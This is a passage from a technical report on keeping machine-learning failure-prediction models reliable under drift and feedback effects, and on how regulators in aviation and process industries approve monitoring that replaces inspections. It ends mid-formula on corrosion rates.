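The conformal guarantee depends on new data resembling the old, an assumption statisticians call *exchangeability*. Lawal and colleagues tested what happens when this assumption fails, using 12 methods on seven engineering data sets. They trained models under one set of conditions and tested them under another, such as a power plant in hotter weather or a ship's gas turbine at higher speeds.

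When conditions stayed the same, the conformal methods covered at least 94.6 percent of cases on every data set. Under the largest changes, average coverage ranged from 40 to 75 percent across the 11 methods that always gave an interval. Coverage averaged 46 percent on the five data sets in which the new conditions lay entirely outside the training range, and 81 percent on the other two, which involved engines with a new kind of fault and an air-quality sensor in its first winter.

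Some of the apparent successes were useless. On the ship's turbine, one method with its standard settings covered every case, but its intervals were twice as wide as the full range of values in the data. Careful tuning did not help either, because under the largest changes, the settings that had worked best on the old data beat the standard ones only 49 percent of the time.

Several variants of conformal prediction relax the assumption. *Weighted* conformal prediction gives more weight to past cases that resemble the new one. This can correct for a different mix of operating conditions, provided that the same readings still imply the same remaining life. If there are too few similar cases, it gives an infinite interval, which is useless as a prediction. In tests by Lawal and colleagues, this happened in 85 percent of cases under the largest changes. For engines with a new kind of fault, it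 happened in 37 percent of cases, and the intervals contained the true value in 97 percent of the rest, although that coverage was not guaranteed. On a data set of concrete strength, the method gave finite intervals in only 3 percent of cases, and a third of those intervals missed the true value.

For gradual drift, engineers can give recent errors more weight than old ones. *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) explains that coverage then stays approximately right, though it may fall further short as drift increases. Adaptive methods adjust the interval as outcomes arrive, widening it after misses and narrowing it after successes. They are much more useful for a sensor that engineers can compare with a reference instrument every hour than for a gearbox fleet with four faults a year.

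### Causes of drift

Drift often starts when sensors age or when mechanics replace or readjust them. *Condition Monitoring with Machine Learning* (2025) describes an example from wind turbines monitored by the manufacturer Vestas. Researchers trained models on a year of normal operation to predict each turbine's power output from its other measurements. If a turbine later produced less than predicted, that should have been a sign of wear.

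For one typical turbine, a model using all the measurements implied that output was 7 to 8 percent better than expected in every year from 2020 to 2023, as if the turbine had improved with age. The researchers and Vestas attributed this to repeated readjustment of the blade load sensors. A model using only wind speed and air temperature showed a slight decline, reaching 1.4 percent in 2023. The model using all the measurements had the smaller average error in its first test year, 4.9 percent compared with 6.6 percent, so an operator choosing on accuracy would have picked the misleading model.

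Repairs can have a similar effect. A healthy new bearing has its own vibration pattern, and a part from another supplier may wear differently. The FAA advises airlines with both monitored and unmonitored aircraft to consider controlling which parts move between the two groups, using a tracking system if necessary.

Operating conditions change when an airline moves aircraft to a hotter route or a plant starts making a new product. The causes of failure can also change as a fleet ages. Assembly errors may cause most gearbox faults in the first years and fatigue cracks most of them later, so a model trained on the early years will have few examples of cracks. *Machine Learning Methods for Small Data and Upstream Bioprocessing Applications* (2025), a review of biological manufacturing, adds that plants may change their equipment or add and remove sensors.

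A software update can change the data even when the machine itself hasn't changed. If the new version averages vibration over ten seconds instead of one, short peaks shrink and a damaged bearing may look healthy. In large computer systems, software and hardware updates are a known cause of drift in failure prediction, according to *Sustainable Machine Learning Retraining* (2025).

### When maintenance removes the evidence

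When a plant acts on a failure prediction, it can no longer observe whether the part would have failed. Suppose a model correctly gives each of 100 gearboxes a 30 percent risk of failure. About 30 would fail if left alone, but the plant replaces all 100 and none fails, so the model appears to have greatly overestimated the risk. If engineers then lower its probabilities to match, staff may leave the next damaged gearboxes in service.

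Doctors have the same problem. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure. If doctors treat the patients in time, the low blood pressure never occurs and the predictions look wrong. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows that if a model is well calibrated both before and after people start using it, using it has not changed the outcomes. If gearboxes with a predicted 30 percent risk still fail 30 percent of the time, either nobody is acting on the predictions or the repairs aren't working.

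Records from the Blayais nuclear power station in France show how hard it can be to tell afterwards whether an alarm was false. Leaves and other river debris can clog the station's cooling-water filters and cause a reactor to shut down automatically. In *What Streaming Anomaly Detection Finds (and Misses) in Industrial Time Series*, Parrino, Ajenjo and colleagues (2026) tested 29 anomaly detection methods on hourly data from 1996 to 2021, a period with 20 such shutdowns. Many of the methods raised an alarm on 20 March 2007, when high river flow and a strong tide made clogging likely. No shutdown followed, so the alarm counted as false, but the researchers suggest that staff may have prevented one by acting early. Two other common false alarms coincided with planned reactor shutdowns. The power company, EDF, does not yet use any of these methods in operation.

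NASA's simulated engines never receive maintenance, so they can't fill the gap. *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates* (2026) used them to compare overhaul policies, but had to assume the effect of an overhaul.

A workshop can recover some of the lost evidence by examining the parts that staff remove after alerts. Dismantling a gear can't show when it would have failed, so engineers can have the model predict something the workshop can check, such as whether the gear has a crack longer than 2 millimetres.

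### How long drift can go unnoticed

Suppose a model catches 95 percent of faults when it enters service, and then a sensor change reduces this to 80 percent. The model now misses four times as many faults. If the fleet has four faults a year, the chance of a year without a miss is still 0.8⁴, or 41 percent.

| Misses in a year with four faults | Model still catches 95% | Model now catches 80% |
|---|---|---|
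| None | 81% | 41% |
| One | 17% | 41% |
| Two or more | 1.4% | 18% |

A year without a miss is therefore only weak evidence that nothing has changed. The worse model still has a 7 percent chance of missing nothing in three years. On average, its first miss comes with the fifth fault, after about 15 months. A single miss doesn't prove drift, because the original model also has a 19 percent chance of at least one miss a year. Two misses in a year would be strong evidence of drift, but the operator would probably wait years for them, and either miss could lead to an accident.

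A *cumulative sum* chart, or CUSUM, makes better use of the same outcomes by adding up the evidence as it arrives. To detect a fall in the share of faults caught from 95 to 80 percent, the chart adds ln(0.20/0.05), or 1.39, to a running total for each missed fault. Each fault caught subtracts 0.17, because ln(0.80/0.95) is −0.17, so about eight catches offset one miss. The total never goes below zero. If the chart signals drift at a total of 2, two misses will set it off as long as the model catches no more than four faults between them.

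Franck and colleagues designed a chart of this kind to detect a loss of calibration. In their simulations, it took an average of 37 outcomes to signal that the odds of the event had doubled. When nothing had changed, it still signaled about once every 230 outcomes. But the simulated probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the events were common. A fleet may make thousands of predictions for each failure, and when a machine with a predicted 1 in 1,000 chance of failure survives, that outcome provides almost no information, so the chart would need far more than 37 outcomes to detect the same change.

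### Earlier signs of drift

Because misses reveal drift so slowly, operators also look for signs that don't depend on failures. They can compare this month's sensor readings with the training data and investigate any change. This gives results within days, but it can't show whether the change matters. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) examined eight supply-chain prediction tasks during the COVID-19 pandemic. Standard tests found that the inputs had changed in all eight, but the loss of coverage ranged from less than 1 percent to more than 70 percent. The size of the input change barely predicted the size of the loss.

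Predictions can also fail while the inputs look normal. For the air-quality sensor, Lawal and colleagues trained models on data up to the end of November 2004 and tested them on the following months. At most 1.6 percent of the new readings fell outside the training range on any single measurement, yet one method's 95 percent intervals covered only 69 to 74 percent of cases in each month from December to March. The weather and the ageing of the sensor had changed what its readings meant. A check on combinations of measurements might have given some warning, since the weighted conformal method returned no answer for 68 percent of the winter hours.

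Engineers can test the sensors by looking for frozen values, gaps in the data and disagreement with neighbouring sensors. The FAA wants airlines to identify any loss of monitoring data as early as possible, through an automatic alert or a trained technician. These checks find broken sensors and failed transmissions, but they don't show whether evidence of damage reaches a working sensor. At Turøy, most of the metal from the broken gear never reached the chip detectors.

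A rise in false alarms is another early sign of drift, because healthy machines provide plenty of data. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) describes a model that detects cyberattacks on a small water-treatment plant built for research. Researchers trained it on data from 2015 and set its alarm threshold to give false alarms in 0.1 percent of ten-second periods, or about one every three hours. On data from 2017, the rate rose to around 1 percent, or three to four an hour.

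The researchers then reset the limit using the 2017 data. The false alarm rate stayed low in 2019, but the model no longer detected attacks well. Retraining it on the 2017 data gave the same result. The 2019 data contained only about a dozen attacks, and cyberattacks differ from worn bearings, but the test shows that a model can get worse at detection while its false alarm rate stays normal. An operator that tracks only false alarms could reset the limit, see the rate return to normal and wrongly conclude that the model works again.

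Workshop findings provide more direct evidence. A workshop that keeps opening random samples of gearboxes the model has not flagged can find missed damage before anything fails. The samples need to be fairly large. If the workshop finds no damage in 50 gearboxes, up to 5.8 percent of the unflagged gearboxes could still be damaged, which would be 58 in a fleet of 1,000. Annual samples may also miss faults that start and lead to failure within weeks.

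None of these checks is enough alone, but they fail in different ways. Once a few outcomes arrive, engineers should compare the size of the errors with those in the original tests. Across the methods and data sets that Lawal and colleagues studied, coverage fell most where errors had grown most, so an increase in the first few errors is a useful warning.

### Reporting missed and unconfirmed faults

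Ten airlines that each have four faults a year have 40 in total. If a faulty software update reduced the model's detection rate from 95 to 80 percent in all ten fleets, the expected number of misses would rise from two a year to eight, and the chance of no misses would be about 1 in 7,500. Each airline alone would have a 41 percent chance of a year without misses, so somebody has to collect reports from all ten to detect the drop reliably.

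The FAA's guidance covers two kinds of error in monitoring systems that it has certified to replace or change maintenance tasks. One is a fault that the system was certified to identify but missed, and that maintenance later confirmed. The other is a fault that the system reported but that workshop testing did not confirm. Operators should have a way to report both kinds of error to the FAA and to the company that holds the design approval, often the manufacturer.

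This reporting provision applies to operators that don't have to run a continuing analysis and surveillance system, which airlines use to check whether their maintenance is working. The FAA expects operators that must run one to connect their health monitoring to it. The guidance is not legally binding. European guidance on AI in aviation also calls for monitoring in service.

Missed faults are reported only if someone recognises them as misses. A mechanic who finds a cracked gear has to know that the model should have detected it, or the crack will be recorded as an ordinary defect. When a workshop cannot confirm a fault the model predicted, the model may have been wrong, or the workshop's test may not have reproduced the conditions in which the fault appears. Reporting only the total number of misses would hide a problem confined to one fleet. If nine airlines have no drift and the tenth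 has a badly adjusted sensor, the combined figures will barely change. Reports should therefore identify the aircraft, the sensor and the version of the model.

### Retraining and version control

Once drift is confirmed, the operator has to decide whether to restore inspections, and engineers will usually want to update the model. The amount of new evidence they need depends on how the update could change the alerts:

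| Change | What it can affect | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Software rewrite meant to leave the scores unchanged | Nothing, if it is correct | Identical scores from both versions on the same recorded data |
| Corrected probabilities, with the alert limit moved to match | The stated risks, but not which machines get alerts | A calibration check on data not used for the correction |
| New alert limit | Which machines get alerts, and how early | Misses, late alerts and false alarms at the new limit |
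| Retrained model or new type of sensor | Every score | A new test on failures that the model did not train on |

The last requirement is hard to meet when failures are scarce. If engineers add the 59 failures from the original test to the training data, they can no longer use them to test the new model. If they keep the failures for testing but try many versions on them, one may pass by luck. For example, if they try 20 versions that each miss 5 percent of faults, and the versions' misses are independent, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one will catch all 59.

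Frequent updates cause a similar problem. If there are four faults a year and a new version every three months, each version is in service for an average of only one fault. Even after ten years of using the model, the operator may have almost no experience with the current version. There is a good case for rarely updating a model that replaces a safety inspection, and for not letting it keep learning in service.

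Retraining can also make a model worse if the new data include the effects of its own alerts. Gearboxes that staff replaced after an alert appear in the records as not having failed, so a model retrained on those records may learn that the warning signs are harmless. *Decision Support under Prediction-Induced Censoring* (2026) describes a similar loop in systems that allocate computing capacity, where decisions hide some of the outcomes needed for later training and the errors reinforce themselves. Engineers can reduce this problem by labelling each removed gearbox with what the workshop found and leaving out those that nobody examined.

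For version control, the operator's records should link every score to the model version, its training data, the alert limit, the software that processed the readings and the sensors fitted at the time, so that staff can establish exactly what produced each alert. The FAA requires airlines with an authorised monitoring programme to have a procedure for analysing how changes to the monitored fleet could affect that authorisation. Version records also help when a chart signals drift, because one of the first questions Franck and colleagues suggest asking is whether someone updated the model without recalibrating it.

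Before switching, the operator can run the old and new versions side by side on live data but use only the old one to decide what maintenance to do. If their predictions for a gearbox differ, a mechanic can open it and see which was right. This tests the new version on current equipment without relying on it, but it won't reveal faults that both versions miss. The operator should keep the old version in working order after the switch, so that engineers can return to it if the new one performs badly and investigators can reproduce its scores after an accident.

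## Obtaining approval in aviation

In the United States, monitoring can replace a required maintenance task at an airline only after two approvals. The manufacturer first obtains design approval for the monitoring system, and the airline then obtains authorization to use it in its maintenance programme. The FAA describes both steps in Advisory Circular 43-218, its guidance on health monitoring. It issued the circular together with a policy notice in July 2022, according to AIN's *FAA Issues Guidance for Aircraft Health Programs* (2022). The FAA made editorial changes to the circular in December 2025.

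### Design approval

The FAA calls a monitoring system *certified for credit* if its design approval allows it to add to, replace or intervene in accepted maintenance practices. The aircraft's manufacturer usually applies for this approval, but another company can apply to add sensors to an existing aircraft type, as it could for any other modification.

The applicant first rates the criticality of the *root system*, the aircraft system that benefits from the monitoring, by how serious its failure would be. Criticality affects every later requirement, including how often the sensors take readings and how reliably and securely the data reach the ground. If the monitoring fulfils a legal requirement, such as an airworthiness directive, the root system counts as critical by default. An airworthiness directive required the tie-clip inspections in the FAA's 1996 trial, so a sensor that replaced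 them would fall under this rule even though each clip is a small part.

Prediction models usually run on ground computers, which are not part of the certified aircraft. The FAA wants these computers to be as accurate and dependable as the rest of the monitoring process. Most are ordinary commercial machines, and the manufacturer may set a minimum standard for them.

The manufacturer should also give airlines the means to decode the data the aircraft records. An airline could train its own model on these data, but it couldn't use the model for credit without design approval, because the FAA authorizes an airline only for fleets whose monitoring system it has already approved. The airline needs no authorization to use the model for extra jobs that don't affect airworthiness. The airline can also act before the approved alert limit is reached. In the FAA's example, the manufacturer's alert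 comes when a brake has 2 percent of its wear left, and the airline removes the brake at 5 percent to avoid a more expensive repair.

### The airline's authorization

The FAA grants the authorization through operations specification D302, one of the documents that set out what an individual operator may do. The airline must notify its FAA oversight office at least 90 days before it starts using monitoring for credit. This gives the office time to consult the FAA's design and maintenance specialists, but the FAA does not have to answer within those 90 days.

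In its submission, the airline names the fleet and the monitored systems, and explains how it will use the data in its maintenance programme. It includes the manufacturer's standards for transmitting, protecting and analysing the data. It also explains who receives alerts, how staff will deal with missing data and which department is responsible. An airline can hire the manufacturer or another firm to run the monitoring, but remains responsible for the result.

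Anyone who relies only on monitoring data to decide that an aircraft system is safe must hold an FAA mechanic's or repairman's certificate. The FAA gives the example of using the data to confirm that a system works instead of opening a panel to test it. Staff who use the data to adjust inspection intervals may not need a certificate, but they need training. A data scientist without a certificate could therefore build the model and recommend a longer interval, but couldn't use the absence of an alert as grounds for clearing a particular aircraft to fly.

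The FAA also rules out using monitoring as a substitute for a *required inspection item*. This term covers only maintenance work that a second, specially authorized person must inspect because a mistake could endanger the aircraft. If a mechanic refits a flight control, for example, an authorized colleague has to check the job, whatever the sensors indicate. The H160 accident off Brazil shows why such checks matter. The rule doesn't prevent monitoring from replacing many scheduled inspections for wear and damage.

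Advisory Circular 43-218 gives no minimum detection rate and does not mention machine learning. By the time an airline applies, the manufacturer should already have shown that the system works, so the airline mainly has to show that it can use the system as approved. Guidance on how much evidence the manufacturer needs is more detailed for helicopters.

### The older helicopter guidance

A helicopter's rotor and gearbox contain parts whose failure alone can bring down the aircraft, and operators have monitored vibration in both for decades using health and usage monitoring systems (HUMS). The FAA's guidance on approving these systems is Miscellaneous Guidance 15 (MG 15), an appendix to Advisory Circular 29-2C. *PHM Standards Panel 2012*, an FAA presentation (Walz, 2012), defines credit in almost the same way as the newer circular, but its definition also covers changes to flight operations.

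*Certifiable Condition-Based Maintenance in Civil Aviation* (Meissner, Wicke and Wende) divides MG 15 into three subjects: installing the equipment, validating the credit, and keeping the system working. To validate a credit, the applicant provides evidence that the algorithms and their limits are effective. The guidance covers the whole process, from the sensor to the maintenance decision. It also allows for other safeguards that reduce the criticality of the monitoring, as *HUMS* (Lougee, 2002) explains.

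Ordinary ground computers were already a concern, and according to Rajamani, MG 15 suggests compensating for them with dissimilar hardware, parallel routes for retrieving the data, or independently developed software. If two different programs process the same vibration recording and agree, a programming error in one is unlikely to have hidden a fault, but both would still miss a fault that the sensor did not pick up.

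EASA no longer recognises MG 15 for certifying vibration monitoring. Its own guidance, in *CS-29 Amendment 12* (2024), distinguishes three uses. In the first, monitoring only provides extra information, and the operator may not drop any safety task because of it. In the second, operating rules require the monitoring, as for offshore flights, and it adds protection to a helicopter that already has other safeguards. The third use is for credit, and it is the only one for which EASA expects a minimum amount of data from tests or directly applicable service experience before approval.

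### How much evidence EASA expects

EASA distinguishes between *direct evidence* and *indirect evidence*. Direct evidence includes tests in which a fault develops naturally or engineers seed one, trials on a helicopter, and faults found in service. Simulations and good results in other applications are indirect evidence, which can support a request for credit but can't replace direct evidence.

The applicant can use a table to plan how many pieces of direct evidence to collect, based on the severity of the failure and a class from 1 to 3. Class 1 is for monitoring that is hard to characterise and only meets the standard performance targets. An application moves to a higher class if the fault behaves predictably, if the monitoring has larger safety margins, or if an independent inspection could find the fault.

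| If the fault goes undetected | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic failure | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Hazardous failure | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Major failure | 4 | 3 | 2 |

The numbers apply separately to how the damage progresses and how likely the monitoring is to detect it. A class 1 application for a catastrophic failure could therefore require 14 tests, although EASA accepts fewer for damage progression if the applicant can justify it. Each test normally counts as one piece of evidence, however many vibration readings it produces.

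These numbers are far smaller than the 59 failures needed to show a miss probability below 5 percent. By the same formula, a system that detected seven faults out of seven could still miss up to 35 percent of faults. But EASA's method doesn't rely on counting detections. In its worked example, engineers measure how far the readings from damaged parts lie above the alert limit and how much those readings vary.

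Suppose a vibration monitor has an alert limit of 5, and in seven tests cracked gears give readings that average 10, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1. The limit is five standard deviations below the average, so if the readings follow a normal, bell-shaped distribution, only about 3 in 10 million will fall below it. Seven tests are too few to establish the average and spread precisely, so the engineers add a safety margin by assuming an average of 9 and a standard deviation of 2. The limit is then only two standard deviations below the average, and about 2.3 percent of readings from cracked gears would be too low to raise an alert.

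Measuring the margin gets much more information out of each test than recording a hit or a miss, but it relies on assumptions about untested gears. EASA therefore asks applicants to consider the worst foreseeable case, including differences between helicopters and in assembly, maintenance and operating conditions. Applicants must also show that a detectable stage of damage *systematically* comes before the failure. Before the Turøy accident, engineers had assumed that a damaged gear would shed plenty of metal before it broke. Testing more gears that did so would not have revealed the mistake.

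The warning time matters too. EASA's *prognostic interval* is the shortest time for which the applicant has shown that a part can run safely after its damage becomes detectable. It should be at least three times the longest permitted gap between data reviews. EASA suggests reviewing the data at least every 15 flight hours, which would call for a prognostic interval of 45 flight hours, or 90 for the more demanding category. This is somewhat stricter than the Ministry of Defence's inspection rule, which allows for two chances to detect damage.

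### Limits for catastrophic failures

A monitor that is good at detecting cracks gives no protection while it is broken, so EASA sets a separate limit on how often the system may fail in a way that prevents detection. The system includes the ground computers. The limit depends on how much else protects the aircraft, as EASA's worked examples show:

| Failure to prevent | Other protection | Highest permitted rate of such monitoring failures | Software level |
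|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Not enough to relax the limit | 1 in a billion flight hours | A |
| Catastrophic | One independent chance to find the damage, or evidence that the damage is rare | 1 in 10 million | B |
| Hazardous | One independent chance to find the damage | 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Hazardous | Two or more independent chances, or one together with evidence that the damage is rare | 1 in 10,000 | C |

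A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so nobody can demonstrate a rate of one failure in a billion hours by running the system. Engineers instead analyse how the equipment could fail and add duplicate parts where necessary. They develop the software under a controlled process, which is strictest at level A.

Keeping one effective, independent inspection makes the limit for a catastrophic failure a hundred times less strict. It can also reduce the number of tests in class 1 from seven to five. A manufacturer therefore has a good reason to keep the mechanic's inspection at a longer interval instead of dropping it. But the inspection has to be frequent enough to fall within the warning period, so an inspection every 500 hours would not qualify for a bearing that fails within 300 hours of the first flake.

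The software levels matter for machine learning because models often run on ordinary computers. At levels A and B, EASA does not want an applicant to rely on such computers without an independent means of verifying the result. A model on a standard commercial server therefore could not be the only protection against a catastrophic gearbox failure, even if it had detected every crack in the tests.

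EASA considers it very difficult to show that a vibration monitoring system is reliable enough for a pilot to land immediately on its warning. It wants manufacturers to prevent failures this urgent through the design of the gearbox. Norway's investigators made a similar recommendation after the Turøy helicopter crash.

### Controlled service introduction

Some assumptions are hard to check before a system enters service. EASA therefore normally expects a *controlled service introduction*, a planned period in which the manufacturer and operators check how the system performs. The recommended minimum is eight helicopters, two operators, two years and 5,000 flight hours. EASA also suggests targets that an applicant can adapt, such as less than one false alarm per 1,000 flight hours across the fleet and a real need for maintenance behind more than one alert in five.

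The suggested target for detection is 100 percent, but the trial may provide very little evidence of whether it is met. If damage starts once every 100,000 flight hours, the chance that any will appear in 5,000 hours is about 5 percent. The trial is a much better test of whether the data arrive, whether staff review them on time and how many false alarms they must handle.

Operators can normally use an approved credit before the trial ends. If the manufacturer needs results from the trial to complete its evidence, EASA grants only part of the credit, or none, and the full credit typically requires separate approval. For instance, a manufacturer that wants to extend an inspection interval from 10 to 100 hours might start at 30.

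This EASA guidance explicitly allows applicants to use machine learning models that combine several vibration measurements and learn what is normal for a helicopter or a fleet. These models have to pass the same demonstration as a simple alert limit. A model that hasn't passed can provide extra information, but staff may not rely on it for credit, which includes using it to decide what to do about an ordinary alert. For example, a mechanic could not leave a gearbox in service after a vibration alert just because an unapproved model scored it as healthy.

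### The SAE recommended practices

SAE International, a standards organisation, has published two guides to obtaining credit for other aircraft. ARP5987A (April 2024) covers engines, and ARP7122 (May 2025) extends the approach to the whole aircraft. Rajamani, who worked on both documents, expects ARP7122 to replace ARP5987A soon.

ARP7122 reduces the design work to nine questions. The first is whether the monitoring is justified. The next six concern its design, including what protects the aircraft if the monitoring fails. The last two cover the documents, upkeep and continued validation. MSG-3 allows monitoring only as a full or partial replacement for an existing task, but ARP7122 can also be used for a new aircraft that never had an inspection to replace.

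One step is to set success criteria, and another SAE document defines measures the applicant can use. Neither the questions nor the measures include a minimum acceptable score. Rajamani describes ARP7122 as a roadmap rather than a prescriptive document. SAE's committees are working on more prescriptive guidance, but Rajamani expects it to take a while.

### European rules for AI

A prediction model raises a further problem for certification. Engineers normally show that aviation software is correct by tracing each part of it to a written requirement. A neural network's behaviour comes from its training data, so nobody can point to the requirement behind each of its internal numbers. Europe is developing rules to deal with this, but most of them were still drafts in early December 2026:

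| Document | Purpose | Status |
|---|---|---|
| NPA 2025-07 | Detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation | EASA published the proposal on 10 November 2025 |
| Second proposal | The next step in the same rulemaking | Planned for 2026 |
| EASA AI concept paper, issue 3 | Guidance for applicants | EASA published a proposed version on 3 June 2026 |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Industry standard for developing machine learning systems | Draft, due on 31 December 2026 |

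EASA (2026) described this work in a September paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities. NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment, responds to the European Union's AI Act, which sets requirements for high-risk AI across many industries. The September paper lists the first proposal among EASA's recent work but not the second. Issue 2 of the concept paper, from March 2024, covers AI that assists people or cooperates with them.

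The industry standard has two numbers, ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 at SAE. The European standards body EUROCAE gives the target date on *WG-114*, its page for the working group responsible. The group scheduled another meeting for 7 December 2026 and expects to finish the supporting information and worked use cases only in June 2027. A company that wants approval before then has to agree much of its method with the regulator case by case.

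EASA wants the amount of evidence to depend on the risk and on how much people rely on the AI. It proposes that a tool used by an approved organisation, such as an airline or maintenance company, may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output for safety without such verification, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk.

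If mechanics continue to open every gearbox at the usual interval, they check the model's results whether or not it raises an alert. When they open a gearbox only after an alert, they can confirm the faults the model reports but don't check for those it misses. By EASA's principle, a model that triggers inspections should therefore need qualification just as much as one that replaces them.

The proposed rules also address the model's data and operating domain. EASA suggests that authorities ask how the applicant selected and labelled the data, whether the tests include abnormal conditions, what the system should not be used for, and how the operator will detect drift. It adds that putting a person "in the loop" is not enough. An engineer who receives a risk score but can't see the readings behind it is unlikely to notice when the score is wrong.

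### Credits already granted

The clearest examples on airliners involve aircraft structures. Rajamani reports that ARP7122 describes five recent monitoring projects, two of them by Delta Air Lines' maintenance division. One monitors the aft pressure bulkhead of the Boeing 737NG, the wall at the back of the pressurised cabin, and the other monitors the structure around Wi-Fi antennas on the Boeing 737-800. Rajamani doesn't specify which inspections the sensors replaced, or whether either system uses a learned model. A sensor that detects cracks directly may need only a fixed limit instead of a learned model.

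These projects fall outside Level 3 of MSG-3, which covers only aircraft systems. Structural monitoring has its own approval route, and IATA notes that the FAA has a generic issue paper on qualifying sensors to detect structural damage.

There are also reports of a monitoring option in the Boeing 787's maintenance programme, but they are not enough to confirm a credit without the programme document or an approval that identifies the replaced task. For engines, Rajamani uses the oil debris monitor to illustrate how a credit would work but does not report that a regulator granted one. Airlines have monitored engine vibration since the 1970s because the FAA required it, so this monitoring added a safeguard rather than replacing one.

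The manufacturer Sikorsky used monitoring data to extend the lives of individual main rotor hubs, the parts that hold a helicopter's blades, according to *Helicopter HUMS Maintenance Credit* by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance. A hub normally has to be retired at a fixed age. Sikorsky's extensions were one-off decisions to postpone retirement, and they did not replace an inspection. Aerossurance does not mention a machine learning model. Extending a part's life because its helicopter has had gentle use can be done with records of that use and a fatigue calculation, without machine learning.

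Meissner and colleagues list other early uses of health monitoring, on the system that takes hot air from the engines and on engine-driven generators. Airlines can use it to avoid breakdowns without changing a required task, so these uses don't by themselves show that anyone granted a credit. None of the cases here shows that a regulator has let a machine learning model replace a required safety inspection, so a first applicant should expect to have no precedent to follow.

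### The dispute over slow adoption

Meissner and colleagues attribute the slow adoption of health monitoring partly to a lack of guidance. They note that helicopter manufacturers have certification guidelines for monitoring, while manufacturers of large aeroplanes have no equivalent. They also list three gaps: only research has offered practical guidance on defining the purpose of monitoring, there is very little regulation of the skills and training staff need, and regulators have extensive rules for hardware but no guidelines on the minimum performance of diagnosis and prediction. They quote a 2023 review by Verhagen and colleagues, which said that regulators, operators and manufacturers still did not recognise certified credit for health management, although Delta's structural projects suggest that this claim was too broad.

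IATA, the airlines' association, asks who is responsible when the manufacturer analyses the data but the airline flies the aircraft, and what happens when an aircraft moves to an airline that doesn't use monitoring. It wants common international standards, because an aircraft may change countries several times in its life, and suggests D302 as a possible template. It also argues that ground computers should need only qualification in proportion to the risk, not full aviation certification. EASA's helicopter guidance partly allows this for less serious failures, but still requires an independent check at the two highest software levels.

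Rajamani is more optimistic. Certification used to be a barrier, but MSG-3 now includes monitoring, the FAA has issued its circular and SAE has published its guides. Rajamani concludes that it will be harder to argue that regulators oppose health monitoring. On this view, the remaining work falls to applicants, who must justify the investment, design a sound system and show that it is safe.

Rajamani and Meissner and colleagues are partly talking about different kinds of guidance. Rajamani is right about the procedure, because an American airline can now find out whom to ask, what to submit and who may sign. But the manufacturer of a large aeroplane still can't look up how many faults its model has to catch, so Meissner and colleagues are right about the standard of performance. That standard is the harder part for anyone with only a few failures to test on.

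The helicopter industry's experience suggests that a clear procedure alone won't produce many credits. The industry has had guidance in MG 15 for more than two decades, yet more than ten years after it appeared, Aerossurance was still reporting one-off extensions and a workshop on how to make wider use of monitoring. This evidence is limited, and MG 15 was less specific than EASA's 2024 guidance.

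Cost is another likely reason. Meissner and colleagues reproduce a survey of 268 companies, some outside aviation, in which the most common reason for not investing in monitoring was the lack of a good business case (63 percent). Seeded fault tests on helicopter gearboxes are expensive, and a manufacturer may need a separate set for each failure mode. If the credit would save only a few hours of inspection a year, as with the airliner tyres, better guidance would not make it worth pursuing.

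## Obtaining approval in process plants and nuclear power stations

In most process plants, the operator chooses the inspection intervals and must be able to justify them by recognised engineering practice. A refinery that wants to use failure predictions to inspect a pipe less often therefore does not need anyone to certify the model. Nuclear power stations are closer to aviation because their licences contain many of the test requirements.

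| Equipment | Who sets the interval | Who must agree |
|---|---|---|
| US refinery or chemical plant | The employer | Nobody in advance, but the regulator can challenge the interval later |
| British pressure equipment | The equipment's user, in a written scheme | An independent competent person |
| Safety instruments in a US nuclear power station | The operator, within the terms of its licence | The nuclear regulator, before the operator switches from fixed intervals to monitoring |

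A refinery can therefore start using a model much sooner than an airline can, but after an accident it can point only to its own reasoning and records, not to a regulator's approval as an airline can.

### Rules on mechanical integrity

In the United States, plants that hold large amounts of highly hazardous chemicals must follow the process safety management standard of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). Its section on mechanical integrity, 29 CFR 1910.119(j), covers pressure vessels, tanks, piping, relief systems, emergency shutdown systems, controls and pumps. *Good Engineering Practices* (2011), a conference paper, quotes the requirement that inspection frequency be "consistent with applicable manufacturers' recommendations and good engineering practices", and higher if experience shows the need. Washington State's rule, *WAC 296-67-037*, has very similar wording.

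The methods must also follow good practice, as OSHA (2016) explains in a memorandum on enforcement. Good practice can come from industry codes, manufacturers or the company's own standards. The rule explicitly calls for shorter intervals after bad experience but does not provide for longer ones after good experience, so an operator has to find support for a longer interval in a code or a manufacturer's advice. The rule took effect in 1992 and does not mention prediction models. However, it counts sensors and alarms as controls, so a plant that relies on a sensor for safety may have to inspect and test the sensor too.

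Refineries take most of their inspection practice from the American Petroleum Institute (API). API 510 covers pressure vessels and API 570 covers piping. API 580 sets out the principles of risk-based inspection, and API 581 gives a method for calculating the risk. API revises these documents every few years and issued new editions of API 510 in 2022, API 580 in 2023, API 570 in 2024 and API 581 in 2025.

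In Britain, the Pressure Systems Safety Regulations 2000 require a *written scheme of examination* before anyone operates most equipment that contains steam or pressurised gas. The scheme lists the vessels, pipes and protective devices that need examination, and specifies how and how often to examine them. A competent person must draw up the scheme or certify that it is suitable. That person is often an engineer from an inspection company, but can be an employee who is sufficiently independent of production.

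To lengthen an interval, the user must convince the competent person that the new scheme is suitable. The user can also postpone a single examination, but only once, and only if the delay creates no danger, the competent person agrees in writing and the user notifies the authorities beforehand. A favourable prediction the day before an examination is therefore not enough to postpone it.

### How risk-based inspection lengthens an interval

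Inspectors measure the thickness of a pipe wall with ultrasound and calculate how fast it is corroding:

corrosion rate = thickness lost / years in service

remaining life = (current thickness − minimum thickness) / corrosion rate.

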